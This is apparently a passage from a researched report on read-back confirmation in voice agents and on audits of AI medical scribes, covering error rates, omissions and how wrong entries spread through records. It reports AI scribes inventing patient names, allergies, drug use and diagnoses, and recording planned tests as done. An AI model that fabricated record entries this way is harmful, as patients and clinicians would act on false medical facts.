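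Long read-backs are harder to check. In another recording, a controller gave a pilot an altitude, an air-pressure setting of 2997 and a speed of 200 knots. The pilot read back 300 knots and then 2977. The controller corrected the pressure setting, which came last, but missed the speed. Long instructions also cause more read-back errors. In Cardosi's sample, instructions with five or more pieces of information made up 4% of the total but 26% of the wrong read-backs. A clinic agent that reads back six fields at once risks the same problems.

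The speaker may also have made the mistake. Chase, Multer and McInnis (2024), in *An Analysis of Freight Railroad Voice Communications*, studied 4,973 radio conversations recorded in 2005 and 2006. They identified 13 cases in which the first speaker did not correct an error in a read-back. In about half of these, the listener had repeated the first speaker's own mistake. They also report that 95% of all errors went undetected, but most of those were lapses in phrasing, such as failing to say the digits of a number one by one, so the figure is weak evidence of how often wrong values get through.

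Some pilots read back what they think they heard and trust the controller to correct any mistakes. Cardosi advises them to ask for a repeat instead. An agent that has heard only part of a phone number should also ask for a repeat, since a caller who isn't listening closely may approve its guess.

People were worse at checking whom a message was for. In 29 exchanges at the centres and 81 at the towers, the pilot answered with a different call sign from the one the controller had used. They cleared up the discrepancy in fewer than half of these cases. It rarely mattered, because controllers could recognise a pilot's voice or see where the aircraft was. But in one tower recording, a pilot accepted a landing clearance meant for another flight of the same airline, 218 instead of 1018 or the reverse. The aircraft landed without incident. An agent that has opened the wrong Joan Petrie's record has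 no such cues to reveal the mistake, so it needs to check her identity separately from the details it is about to store.

Read-back also takes up radio time. At Kansas City, the channel was in use 35% of the time on average and 64% in the busiest hour. Lennertz and colleagues note that a busy channel discourages read-backs. Traffic, bad weather and turbulence fill the channel, so pilots may skip read-back when they most need it.

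### Two ways of confirming a train journey

Telephone systems of the 1990s needed confirmation because their speech recognisers made many mistakes. In *Metrics for evaluating dialogue strategies in a spoken language system*, Danieli and Gerbino compared two versions of an Italian train-timetable service in 1993. The software had a vocabulary of about 800 words and, in the first trial, interpreted only 51% of callers' sentences correctly.

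One version used explicit confirmation. In a sample call, the caller asked to go from Torino to Milano, but the recogniser returned "Trento" for Torino. The system asked, "Do you want to go from Trento to Milano? Yes or No?" When the caller said no, it asked whether Trento was the departure city. The caller said no again, so the system asked where the caller wanted to leave from. After the caller said Torino, the system confirmed Torino and Milano with one question each, bringing the total to five questions.

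The other version used implicit confirmation. A caller asked to travel from Milano to Roma, and the recogniser returned "Merano". The system asked, "At which time do you want to leave from Merano to Roma?" The caller replied, "No, I want to leave from Milano in the evening." The reply corrected the city and answered the question in one sentence. Implicit confirmation worked here because the caller noticed the wrong city and the recogniser handled a longer reply.

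Twenty newcomers and fifteen laboratory staff tried both versions. The last column shows the average call length divided by the success rate, which is the time spent for each caller who got the right information.

| Callers | Confirmation | Successful calls | Turns per call | Time per call | Time per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | Explicit | 77.6% | 20 | 5 min 15 s | 6 min 46 s |
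| Newcomers | Implicit | 51.0% | 11 | 3 min 20 s | 6 min 32 s |
| Staff | Explicit | 96.6% | 21 | 5 min 9 s | 5 min 20 s |
| Staff | Implicit | 83.3% | 11 | 2 min 59 s | 3 min 35 s |

Once failed calls are included, the implicit version saved newcomers almost no time. Staff still benefited from it because they knew how to talk to the system. This way of counting suits a timetable service, where a caller who is mistakenly told about trains from Merano can hang up and try again. But Petrie wouldn't call back about a wrong birthday, because she wouldn't know the clinic had stored it.

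The two versions differed in more than confirmation, which makes their results harder to compare. The explicit version also answered questions about fares and other services, so part of its extra length was unrelated to confirmation. It could ask callers to spell a name or answer in single words, and it kept trying when recognition failed. The implicit version referred callers to a human operator after three requests to repeat.

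Dialogos, a later system from the same laboratory, mixed the two styles. It often confirmed one detail while asking for the next, used yes-or-no questions at other points, and asked for single-word answers when recognition kept failing. Its vocabulary had grown to about 3,500 words, most of them place names. Danieli's *On the use of expectations for detecting and repairing human-machine miscommunication* describes a trial with 500 people across Italy who had never used such a service. In the 923 calls evaluated by then, 84% of callers got the train times they needed. The trial didn't compare Dialogos with another version, so the result doesn't show how much the mixed style contributed.

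### When an implicit confirmation is wrong

In one Dialogos call, a caller wanted to leave "from Pisa at eight", which in Italian sounds enough like "Pisa Aeroporto" that the recogniser chose the airport station. The system said, "From Pisa Aeroporto. Where are you going to?" The caller answered "To Firenze" without correcting the station. The caller changed it to Pisa's central station only when the system asked directly about the whole route.

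Callers who do notice often object without saying "no". Danieli found that Italians tended to repeat themselves more loudly. Dialogos therefore compared each reply with the expected answers. If it had asked for a departure city and the caller named a new destination, it treated the reply as a correction and went back to the question about the destination.

*Problem Spotting in Human-Machine Interaction* (Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues, 1999) reports on calls by 20 people to two Dutch timetable systems. Callers used 7.1 words on average after a wrong implicit confirmation, compared with 3.4 after a wrong explicit question. Three of the 29 wrong implicit confirmations got no reply. Of the 26 replies, 24 contained a correction but only four contained the word "no", so software that checked only for "no" would have missed at least 20 of the 24 corrections.

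The analysis by Krahmer and colleagues doesn't show that callers catch most wrong implicit confirmations. It left out 44 exchanges, including those in which a caller accepted a wrong value, and they don't report how many were of that kind. Callers may have missed hardly any wrong implicit confirmations if only a few of the 44 were, or as many as 60% if all of them were and all followed implicit confirmations.

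The recogniser could also get the correction wrong. Krahmer and colleagues cite a 1998 study in which the error rate was 16% after a correct recognition and 44% after a wrong one. They suggest using implicit confirmation while a call goes well and switching to explicit questions at the first signs of trouble.

### PARADISE and the price of a longer call

Danieli and Gerbino could show that explicit confirmation led to more successful calls and took longer, but had no way to decide which mattered more. Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, proposed letting users decide. The method first measures success by comparing the values the system ended up with against the ones the caller was supposed to convey:

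κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the share of values that match, and P(E) is the share that would match by chance. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing. The method then subtracts costs c<sub>i</sub>, such as the number of turns spent on repairs:

Performance = αN(κ) − Σ w<sub>i</sub>N(c<sub>i</sub>)

N puts every measure on the same scale by expressing it as a number of standard deviations from its average. To find the weights α and w<sub>i</sub>, researchers ask callers how satisfied they were and use regression to estimate how strongly success and each cost predict their answers.

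Walker and colleagues illustrated this with invented ratings from 16 callers, loosely modelled on the Italian systems. Success had a weight of 0.40 and repairs 0.78. The implicit system scored higher, at 0.44 against −0.44, even though it got more values wrong. Because the data are invented, they are not evidence that real callers prefer implicit confirmation.

Satisfaction ratings are a poor measure of the harm done by a silent error. In a test, κ would be lower because the clinic's agent stored the wrong birthday, 30 May. But Petrie, who thinks the call went well, would rate it highly, so the regression would give wrong birthdays little weight.

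### Learning a threshold from failed calls

Many systems of the early 2000s rejected any value whose recogniser confidence score fell below a fixed threshold, so they accepted some wrong values and rejected some right ones. Bohus and Rudnicky (2005), in *A principled approach for rejection threshold optimization in spoken dialog systems*, used records from a conference-room booking system to estimate how much each kind of error reduced the chance of a successful booking. They then set a separate threshold for each stage of the conversation.

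If accepting a wrong value does twice as much damage as rejecting a right one, the system should reject any value it is less than 67% sure of. This is a simplified version of the calculation that Wang and colleagues applied to penalties for wrong answers.

The two kinds of error may be closer in damage than that. *Modeling the cost of misunderstanding errors in the CMU Communicator dialog system* reports the surprising result that they traded off equally over a wide range. Callers to that system could probably correct a wrong value later in the conversation, which would have made it less harmful.

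A clinic could use this approach to learn which errors stop callers from booking an appointment, but not how harmful a missing allergy is, because the booking succeeds even when the allergy isn't recorded.

The reply to a confirmation is also uncertain evidence. The timetable system with implicit confirmation treated a city as confirmed if the caller answered the next question without objecting. Suppose an agent is 90% sure of a value, and callers object to 60% of wrong values and 1% of right ones (invented figures). If the caller doesn't object, the agent should be about 96% sure. That may be enough for an appointment time, but it is far below the 99.96% the clinic needed for the allergy.

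In *Constructing Accurate Beliefs in Spoken Dialog Systems*, Bohus and Rudnicky (2005) trained a model to make this kind of update from callers' replies, and it did much better than the usual fixed rules. *Belief Updating in Spoken Language Interfaces*, by Bohus, reports a later user study in which the approach made conversations shorter and more successful across a wide range of recognition error rates. In *Error Awareness and Recovery in Conversational Spoken Language Interfaces*, Bohus (2007) also had a working system learn from experience which way of recovering from a failure was most likely to succeed.

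### What carries over to present agents

The old thresholds don't carry over to agents built on language models. A timetable recogniser scored each result and chose from a short list of words, so its typical mistake was to confuse similar names, such as Roma and Arona. A language-model agent can write any string of digits, including one nobody said, and may have no comparable score for it. Using past conversations to estimate the damage still works wherever the damage shows up in the outcome.

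Explicit confirmation questions have probably lost part of their advantage. They helped early systems because "yes" and "no" are easy to recognise, but a language model can also interpret "No, I want to leave from Milano in the evening" if the words are recognised correctly. Recognising them is still difficult, as it was for Ray and Barres's voice agents, and the caller still has to notice the mistake. Callers had good reason to listen closely to a system that misunderstood every second sentence, but they may pay less attention to an agent that is nearly always right.

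The 78% from air traffic control comes from professionals who know what a read-back is for. Hospitals train staff in a similar routine. In an example from AHRQ's *Tool*, a training page from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, one team member calls out a falling blood pressure, another repeats the numbers, and the first answers "Correct." Petrie has had no such training and may mistake a repeated date for politeness, so the agent has to make clear that it wants an answer. But she knows her birthday by heart and doesn't have a controller's workload while she listens. She could catch errors more or less often than a controller does.

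A correct read-back doesn't guarantee a correct entry. A pilot can repeat a radio frequency perfectly and then dial the wrong one, and an agent can say "the thirteenth of May" and send 30 May to the database. The hospital routine guards against this by having the nurse read from the written order. An agent can do the same by preparing the database entry first and reading the value from it.

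## Audits and surveys of records written by AI

How much a read-back can catch depends on how often the entry is wrong. The best evidence of error rates comes from studies of AI scribes, because researchers can compare a scribe's note with a recording of the consultation. They usually examine the draft before a doctor has signed it. A mistake in a draft becomes a silent error only if the doctor misses it, and measuring how often that happens requires experiments with human checkers.

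### An audit of three scribes

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, which they call A, B and C. Fifty-seven were recordings of British doctors with actors as patients, and 45 were simulated American visits. The team wrote the other 40, planting details in 30 of them that scribes tend to get wrong. Scribe A produced two notes per consultation, in different formats, bringing the total to 565 notes.

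Language models did most of the checking. Claude Opus 5 went through every note twelve times, looking for one known type of error in each of the first eleven passes and for anything else in the twelfth. It listed 13,678 possible errors and dropped all but 5,898 as unimportant. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then compared each remaining candidate with the full transcript, with instructions to reject it if they could defend the note at all. A third model settled disagreements. The 618 candidates that survived came from 177 notes, or 31.3% of all the notes.

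The 618 include repeats, because several passes could find the same mistake. Fox and colleagues estimate that there are about 265 separate errors, although another way of grouping them gives between 352 and 529. Repeats don't affect the 31.3%, which is a share of notes.

Two clinicians checked samples of the results without knowing what the models had decided. A doctor on the research team agreed with 20 of the 21 errors the models had accepted, and an independent clinician agreed with all 12 in a separate sample. The samples also contained 13 candidates that the models had rejected, but the clinicians called all 13 genuine errors. Either the models were stricter than the clinicians, or the clinicians tended to agree with whatever they were shown.

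The 31.3% also depends on the mix of consultations. The share of notes with an error was 43.4% for the British recordings, 28.3% for the American visits and less than 20% for the consultations the team had written. Across the scribes, the share ranged from 21.3% for scribe A to 42.3% for scribe C, but this isn't a fair ranking because A received transcripts while B and C had to process audio.

### Which details the scribes got wrong

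This table shows the six largest groups of errors. The last column lists who would know the right answer, which Fox and colleagues did not record.

| Error | Findings | Consultations | Who would know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy or medication missing or wrong | 111 | 33 | Patient, and doctor for new prescriptions |
| Name or sex invented | 93 | 34 | Patient |
| Doctor's diagnosis left out | 53 | 22 | Doctor |
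| "Yesterday" and similar turned into a calendar date | 44 | 17 | Patient |
| Patient's account recorded as a physical examination | 42 | 10 | Doctor |
| Planned test recorded as done | 32 | 11 | Doctor or patient |

Several of the medication errors look normal on the page. One patient took ibuprofen for menstrual cramps, but the medication list showed nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug. The skin cream Cetraben was recorded as the allergy tablet cetirizine. In another note, the scribe wrote one paracetamol tablet at a time when the doctor had said up to two.

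Scribe B recorded an aspirin allergy for a patient with chest pain whose answer to the question about allergies was inaudible on the recording. This is the opposite of the error with Petrie's missing penicillin allergy. Doctors often give aspirin for a suspected heart attack, so a false record of an allergy to it could do serious harm. The £50 cost assumed for a false penicillin allergy in the clinic example would be far too low for this patient.

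The invented identities have a similar cause. When one patient's name was inaudible, scribe C called the patient "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. It described another, who had given his name as John Smith, as a 32-year-old woman. All three scribes sometimes invented a detail when leaving it blank would have been safer. We can't tell from these cases how often the scribes guess, because Fox and colleagues didn't count how often they correctly marked a detail as unknown.

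Scribes B and C also recorded physical examinations in their notes of phone calls. In one call, the doctor said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't, yet Scribe C's note had a physical-examination section describing the patient's rash. Fox and colleagues don't know how many of the 142 consultations were by phone, so they can't give a rate. Software could keep the examination section empty for phone consultations, which would prevent this error without asking anybody.

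In one case, the doctor proposed a thumb spica, a splint that holds the thumb still, then immediately withdrew the suggestion and chose a wrist brace. Scribes A and B both recorded the thumb splint as applied. The mistake resembles the one with Petrie's Tuesday appointment. All 11 findings of this type come from a single consultation, so they show that the error happens but not how common it is.

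When Ontario's government chose AI scribes for its doctors, officials sent every bidder two simulated recordings and clinicians reviewed the resulting notes, according to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026). Of the 20 approved products, 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Nine invented information, such as a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned, and 17 missed important details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests.

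The test used only two recordings, so these counts show how many products made a mistake, not how often each one does. But no official watched the bidders produce their notes, so they could have run the recordings several times and sent the best result. Most still submitted notes with a wrong drug. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, notes that the findings apply to tools in use up to summer 2025. Most of the notes in Fox and colleagues' audit date from August 2026, so the problem has persisted.

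### What a patient record would change

None of the three scribes in the audit had access to a patient record. In a real clinic, the software often fills in the patient's name, sex and date of birth from the existing record, so the scribe doesn't have to guess them. When Fox and colleagues leave out the invented names and sexes, the share of notes with an error falls from 31.3% to 27.3%. Leaving out the invented dates as well reduces it to 24.8%.

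The dates are a less clear case because a scribe in a real clinic knows the day of the appointment and can correctly work out what "yesterday" means. The scribes in the audit apparently used the day the researchers played the recording. One patient said the pain had "started yesterday", and the note gave the start as the morning of 9 August 2026. The patient hadn't mentioned the morning, so knowing the appointment date would have corrected only part of this entry.

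The 24.8% assumes that connecting a scribe to a record prevents every error in these two groups and causes none, so it isn't an estimate for clinics that make the connection. A connection could cause errors if, for example, Petrie's record contains an old phone number and she gives a new one. The scribe then has to choose between them, which the audit didn't test. A connection also doesn't help if it opens the record of the other Joan Petrie.

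### How the review instruction changes the error rate

Fox and colleagues then tested how much their result depended on their method. They had Claude Opus 5 review the 1,295 candidate errors in 115 of the notes again, with a more lenient instruction. The model was now to accept an error if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record, rather than reject it whenever the note could be defended. The notes, the transcripts and the model's settings stayed the same.

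| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidates accepted | Notes with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model for disagreements | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The scribes look excellent or terrible depending on which row of the table one reads. The results also depend on which model checks the notes. Under the same strict instruction, GPT-5.5 found errors in twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5. Adding a second model and a tiebreaker to Claude Opus 5 barely changed the results.

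No row gives the true rate, because each row's instructions define an error differently. Two companies with equally good scribes could therefore advertise errors in 5% and 30% of notes. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe company's study in which an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the company's notes, while clinicians found errors in 6.2% of the same notes. A buyer needs to see the instructions and preferably apply the same ones to every product they are considering.

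In the strict review, the models accepted 32.2% of the candidate errors about wrong doses and measurements and 24.6% of those about invented content, but only 4.5% of those where the scribe had supposedly turned a plan or a possibility into a fact. A number either matches the transcript or doesn't, but a reviewer can nearly always defend a slightly overconfident sentence. Error rates for phone numbers and birthdays should therefore depend less on the reviewer than error rates for whole notes do.

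This uncertainty matters for only some confirmations. In the clinic example, confirming the phone number is worthwhile if the agent gets more than 4.3% of phone numbers wrong. If an audit finds an error rate of 5%, but a slightly different standard would have given 3%, the clinic can't tell whether the agent should confirm the number.

Asking about drug allergies is worthwhile if more than 0.04% of notes miss one. Fox and colleagues' strict review found about 47 separate allergy and medication errors in 565 notes, or one for every 12 notes. Even if only one in a hundred of those errors were a missed drug allergy, the rate would be about 0.08%, twice the break-even point.

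### What doctors report

Doctors who use AI scribes can check the notes against their memory of the visit. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in summer 2024. An AI scribe drafted 7,545 notes for 31 doctors, who rated 356 of the drafts from their own visits. They scored each error for the harm it might do if nobody corrected it, from 0 (negligible) to 5 (serious and imminent).

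| Error | Notes | Notes with a score of 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Something the doctor would have included is missing | 64 (18.0%) | 7 (2.0%) |
| Something nobody discussed (hallucination) | 41 (11.5%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| Something discussed, but wrongly included or attributed | 33 (9.3%) | 5 (1.4%) |
| Bias against a group of patients | 4 (1.1%) | 2 (0.6%) |

Omissions were the most common error, but 22% of the hallucinations were dangerous, compared with 11% of the omissions. In one draft with a score of 4, the scribe added an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain. In another, it left out the patient's remarks about weight loss and fatigue.

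Nineteen drafts (5.3%) contained an error scored 4 or 5. If the rated drafts were typical, about 400 of all 7,545 drafts contained such an error. The rated drafts may not have been typical, because the doctors had volunteered for the pilot and most rated fewer than the researchers had asked for.

The doctors typically rated a note about four hours after the visit, so they could miss an omission because they had also forgotten the remark. The 18% figure is therefore probably too low. Fox and colleagues, who had full transcripts but used a very strict standard, found omissions in 15.4% of notes. The two figures are close, but the methods differ so much that the agreement may be a coincidence.

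The scribe's manufacturer supplied figures on editing for 960 of the notes. Doctors left 14.9% of them unedited, and in the median note they changed 9% of the words. One doctor changed 1.9% of the words on average and another 69.3%. A doctor may have left a note unedited because it was correct or because they signed it without reading it, and the figures don't show which.

In August 2025, Blease, Kharko and colleagues surveyed 1,003 general practitioners in Britain for *Ambient AI in primary care* (2026). Among the 141 who used an AI scribe, 32% said they often or always found errors, and 14% described the errors as significant to critical. Yet 55% rated the scribe's notes as better than standard documentation. Both results can be true because a note can be fuller and better organised than one a busy doctor would have typed and still contain a wrong dose.

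The users reported more errors in some kinds of consultation than in others:

- several patients or carers in the room (38% of users)
- a complex medical history (35%)
- a patient whose first language isn't English (31%)
- a patient with a speech impairment (21%)
- background noise (20%)

An agent can detect some of these conditions during a call and ask more questions when they occur. For instance, if a son calls on his mother's behalf, the agent has to work out whose birthday and whose allergy he is giving. In Taylor and colleagues' pilot, the scribe recorded a spouse's anxiety drug as the patient's.

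Surveys like this one can't measure silent errors well, because doctors can report only the errors they notice. A doctor who never checks the notes would report none. Early adopters may also like the technology more than their colleagues do, and 86% of the users had the same product, Heidi Health.

### AI notes and human notes

A clinic deciding whether to give up its AI scribe needs to know whether notes written by people are any better. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes a comparison by the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for US military veterans. The researchers gave recordings of five simulated visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians. Thirty raters scored the notes for qualities such as accuracy, thoroughness and organisation, without knowing which came from AI.

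Human notes scored higher than AI scribes' notes in all five primary care cases, by as much as 23 points on a 50-point scale, according to epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026). The scribes had the most trouble with background noise and speakers in masks, The Hospitalist reports. Phone lines are often noisy too, so results from quiet rooms may overstate how well a clinic's phone agent performs.

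A much smaller comparison favoured the AI notes instead. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compares one clinician note and one AI note for each of 18 outpatient appointments. The AI notes averaged 37.06 points out of 40 and the clinicians' notes 34.6. The AI's lead came mostly from thoroughness and organisation. It scored slightly lower on accuracy (4.67 out of 5 against 4.83), so a higher total score does not rule out lower accuracy, which matters most for a record.

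Both comparisons used versions of the same rating scale, which may not be reliable. Fox and colleagues cite a study of 220 emergency notes in which two raters' scores for the same note had a correlation of 0.07, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The veterans' study reduces this problem by using several raters per note.

Checking human notes against a recording also reveals many errors. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a second paper on the same consultations, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) used language models to compare 98 clinician-written notes with their transcripts. All 98 differed from the transcript in at least one way that mattered. The British notes averaged 10.7 such differences and the American notes 7.1. This review was looser than the strict one, so the result doesn't mean that clinicians do worse than AI scribes. A fair comparison would use one standard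 to count errors in AI and human notes from the same consultations.

### What patients notice

Patients can see mistakes that a doctor can't, such as a wrong family history or a symptom they never had. Healthwatch England, the official body that represents patients, began looking into AI scribes after people complained of errors in their records. Its *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) includes several accounts from patients who found an error that the health professional had missed. One patient, who also works in healthcare, found a wrong diagnosis in a summary. The provider eventually corrected it but called it a typo.

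These accounts show that errors get past sign-off, but not how often. Healthwatch England collected them through its local branches and a short online survey that anyone could answer. Its *Full Public Committee Papers* (2026) state that 44 people answered the survey, 30 of them had had an appointment with a scribe, and a "small number" reported errors. The organisation says it is unclear whether scribes make more or fewer mistakes than clinicians.

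People also find errors in records written without AI. Pharmacy Business' *1 in 4 adults have spotted errors in their NHS medical records* describes an earlier Healthwatch England survey about health records in general, in which about a quarter of adults had noticed a mistake or a gap. A patient's complaint about a wrong record is therefore weak evidence against AI scribes unless someone can trace the mistake to one.

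Healthwatch England also commissioned a poll of 4,039 adults. Of those with an appointment in the past year, 89% weren't aware of a scribe being used, though many of these appointments probably didn't involve one. But patients who don't know that software wrote their note have less reason to read it closely. In the same poll, 69% said they would be more comfortable with scribes if the health professional clearly committed to checking the notes. Such checks would help catch a wrong diagnosis, but would help less with a detail that only the patient knows, such as when the pain began.

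### Errors that a read-back leaves out

If the clinic's agent missed Petrie's remark about penicillin and reads the entry back, she hears her correct name, birthday, phone number and appointment, and says yes. The record is still dangerous because it leaves out the remark. A read-back can reveal an omission only if the caller notices that something is missing, which is harder than noticing an error.

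In three earlier audits that Fox and colleagues cite, omissions made up between 54% and 86% of the errors that human reviewers counted. The share was lower in their own audit, at 23.1%, largely because the strict reviewers accepted only 6.1% of the candidate omissions. A reviewer can easily reject a candidate omission by arguing that the missing detail wasn't important enough to write down.

The reviewers also forgave an omission if the fact appeared anywhere else in the note. When Fox and colleagues had a model examine 40 rejected omissions, it attributed 10 to this. A doctor who reads the whole note may well find the fact, but software that checks for drug allergies usually reads the allergy field. If the agent mentions Petrie's penicillin allergy only in a summary of the call, the software will treat Petrie as having no allergy. An audit of a database should count that as an error.

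One possible solution is to have a second language model compare the transcript with the record. In their second paper, Fox and colleagues tested how well this works. They made pairs of notes that differed in one fact, which they had removed, added or altered in one version. A model then scored both notes, and the researchers measured how often it gave the flawed one the lower score, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

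The eight designs for the checking model scored between 79% and 94% when the flawed note contained an added or altered fact. When a fact was missing, they scored between 50% and 63%, little better than guessing. Neither rewording the instructions nor letting the model vote several times fixed this. Doctors may not share the weakness, since Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors.

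The models did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. This let them answer specific questions such as "Does the note mention a penicillin allergy?" instead of "Is anything missing?", which gives them nothing to look up. Fox and colleagues built two versions of this check.

| Version | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Correct notes that it flagged |
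|---|---|---|
| Separate steps for listing and checking | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Both steps in a single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Suppose 18% of notes have an omission, as in Taylor and colleagues' pilot, and the rest are correct. For every 100 notes, the single-prompt version would flag about 12, of which 7 would have an omission. A doctor could easily check those 12, but 11 of the 88 unflagged notes would also have an omission. These numbers are optimistic for real products, because the flagging threshold didn't carry over to notes from the three commercial scribes and the researchers had to reset it. Both versions also failed when the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note.

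A form makes missing information easier to find because its fields list what to look for. After the call, the agent can search the transcript for anything relevant to each field, including the ones it left blank. During the call, it can ask about an important blank field directly: "Do you have any drug allergies?" Asking can reveal an allergy the caller hasn't mentioned, which comparing the record with the transcript cannot do.

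But the list covers only facts that have a field. If Petrie says she can no longer climb stairs and the form has no place for it, the agent won't look for it and nobody will notice it's missing. The agent also has to distinguish a blank from "none". In one consultation in the audit, the patient answered the question about allergies, but scribe B left the answer out and recorded a new prescription. A doctor reading that note could easily take the omission to mean the patient had no allergies.

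### Customer databases

None of these audits covers sales calls or customer databases, and their error rates don't apply directly to either. A medical note contains dozens of statements, so the share of notes with an error, 31.3%, is a poor guide to the chance that any one field is wrong. A customer record may have only ten fields, most of them short and exact. But the doctor who signs a scribe's note was present at the consultation, while sales software such as Gong's can write to the database without review by anyone who was on the call.

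Some of the errors probably carry over to sales calls. A scribe that records a planned test as done could record a customer's interest as an order. A customer might also correct themselves, as the doctor did with the thumb splint, by asking for 50 licences and then saying "no, make it 15".

A company can measure its agent's error rate by comparing a sample of recordings with the fields the agent filled in. Cost needn't be an obstacle, since Fox and colleagues spent about $530 on language models to check 565 notes, less than a dollar each. But the sample has to be fairly large. Their 115-note sample put the share of notes with an error between 20.5% and 36.6%, too wide a range to tell whether a new version of the agent is slightly better than the old one. The company should also count errors in each field separately and write down what counts as an error before anyone starts checking.

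## Case reports and tracing studies of wrong entries

The loss from a wrong entry depends partly on what happens after it is stored, such as who reads it, who copies it and how long it takes someone to notice the error. Case reports, which each cover one person, give some of this detail.

### A letter about psychedelic mushrooms

*Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) describes the case of Rebecca Green, a patient in Australia who agreed to let an AI system document her first appointment with a urologist. After surgery for kidney stones in March, Green read the urologist's letter to her family doctor. According to the letter, she was taking small doses of psychedelic mushrooms. Green says she has never taken them.

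The letter also suggested that the mushrooms could explain earlier bleeding around her kidney. That makes the error more dangerous, because a doctor who accepts the explanation has less reason to look for the real cause. Green, who was receiving compensation for a workplace injury, also feared that a mention of illegal drugs could affect her case.

Nobody established how the remark about mushrooms got into the letter. When Green complained, the urologist apologised and corrected the letter, but could say only that the error seemed to come from dictation or transcription. The scribe may have transcribed a word wrongly or added a remark nobody made, or something may have gone wrong when the urologist dictated the letter. Someone would have to compare the recording, the scribe's draft and the final letter to tell which happened.

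The family doctor had little reason to doubt a specialist's letter, so the error was discovered only because Green read the letter herself. She believes a proper review before sending would have caught it. It might have, but the urologist would have had to remember that a remark was never made. Green could have spotted the mistake in seconds if the clinic had shown her the letter first.

### How a wrong entry spreads

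In *AI Scribe Safety*, a letter to a medical informatics journal, Sorin and Klang (2026) point out that other clinicians copy a signed note, referrals summarise it, and billing codes, disease registries and other AI tools draw on it. If a drug dose in the note is wrong, the next medication list may repeat it. Sorin and Klang give no figures, and call for studies that follow errors from the visit into later records.

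This table follows Petrie's missing penicillin allergy through an invented series of events.

| Step | What the next reader sees | Why the error is harder to trace |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic's agent misses her remark | An empty allergy field | The recording still reveals the mistake, if the clinic keeps it |
| A nurse copies her details into a new note | The same gap, with the nurse's name and a later date | The note leads back to the nurse's appointment instead of the call |
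| A program summarises her notes for a hospital | "No known drug allergies" | The gap has become a statement with no source |
| A hospital doctor prescribes amoxicillin, a type of penicillin | A prescription with a doctor's signature | It looks as if somebody checked |
| Another AI system reads her file before the next visit | Three documents that agree | They look like independent evidence, but all go back to one call |

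Clinicians routinely copy text from earlier notes into new ones. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) analysed about 104 million notes on nearly two million patients at the University of Pennsylvania's health system and found that 50.1% of the words duplicated earlier text about the same patient. The share rose from 33.0% in notes from 2015 to 54.2% in those from 2020. A different author had written 45.9% of the duplicated text, so the person who signed a note often can't say where its wording came from.

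*Characterizing the Source of Text in Electronic Health Record Progress Notes* (Wang, Khanna and Najafi, 2017) examined 23,630 hospital progress notes and found that clinicians had typed only 18% of the text. They had copied 46%, and the software had imported the other 36% from elsewhere in the record.

Most copied text is presumably correct, and neither study measured how often errors spread. But the figures show why correcting one note may leave the same mistake in several others. They predate the wide use of AI scribes, which draft each note from a new conversation. That could reduce copying, but Sorin and Klang argue that scribes also give errors another way into the record.

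A wrong entry can also trigger a decision. Fortune (2025) describes a healthy London man in his mid-20s who received an invitation to a diabetic eye screening, although he had never had diabetes. An AI tool called Annie had included the false diagnosis in a summary in his health record, along with an invented hospital address. The patient and a nurse traced the invitation back to the summary. Officials at the National Health Service (NHS) called the incident a one-off human error.

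In this case, the decision exposed the mistake because it led to a letter that made no sense to the patient. The opposite error would be much harder to notice. If a summary had left out a real diagnosis of diabetes, the patient would have received no invitation and might not have wondered why.

### A child's file and a police report

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, consulted 39 social workers at 17 local authorities about AI transcription tools. *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*, published in Professional Social Work, reports that one of these social workers found that a tool had recorded suicidal thoughts the client had never mentioned. The social worker removed the error before it reached the case notes.

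Other errors did get through. Another social worker described colleagues who hadn't proofread properly, leaving wrong names, or someone's chat about their cat, in a child's file. A later reader can easily tell that the chat doesn't belong there, but may take a wrong name for that of a relative or carer. People who grew up in care sometimes read their files years later to understand what happened to them, and by then the social worker who could correct the name may have left.

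Parker (2026) writes in *Scribe and prejudice?* that some social workers spent a few minutes checking a document while others spent hours. She also warns that faulty notes could become evidence in court, but gives no example of this happening.

In December 2025, an AI program in Heber City, Utah, drafted a police report in which an officer turned into a frog. A sergeant explains in FOX 13 News' *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer* that the software had picked up the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background. Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026) repeats the account. Neither outlet reports whether the police filed the draft.

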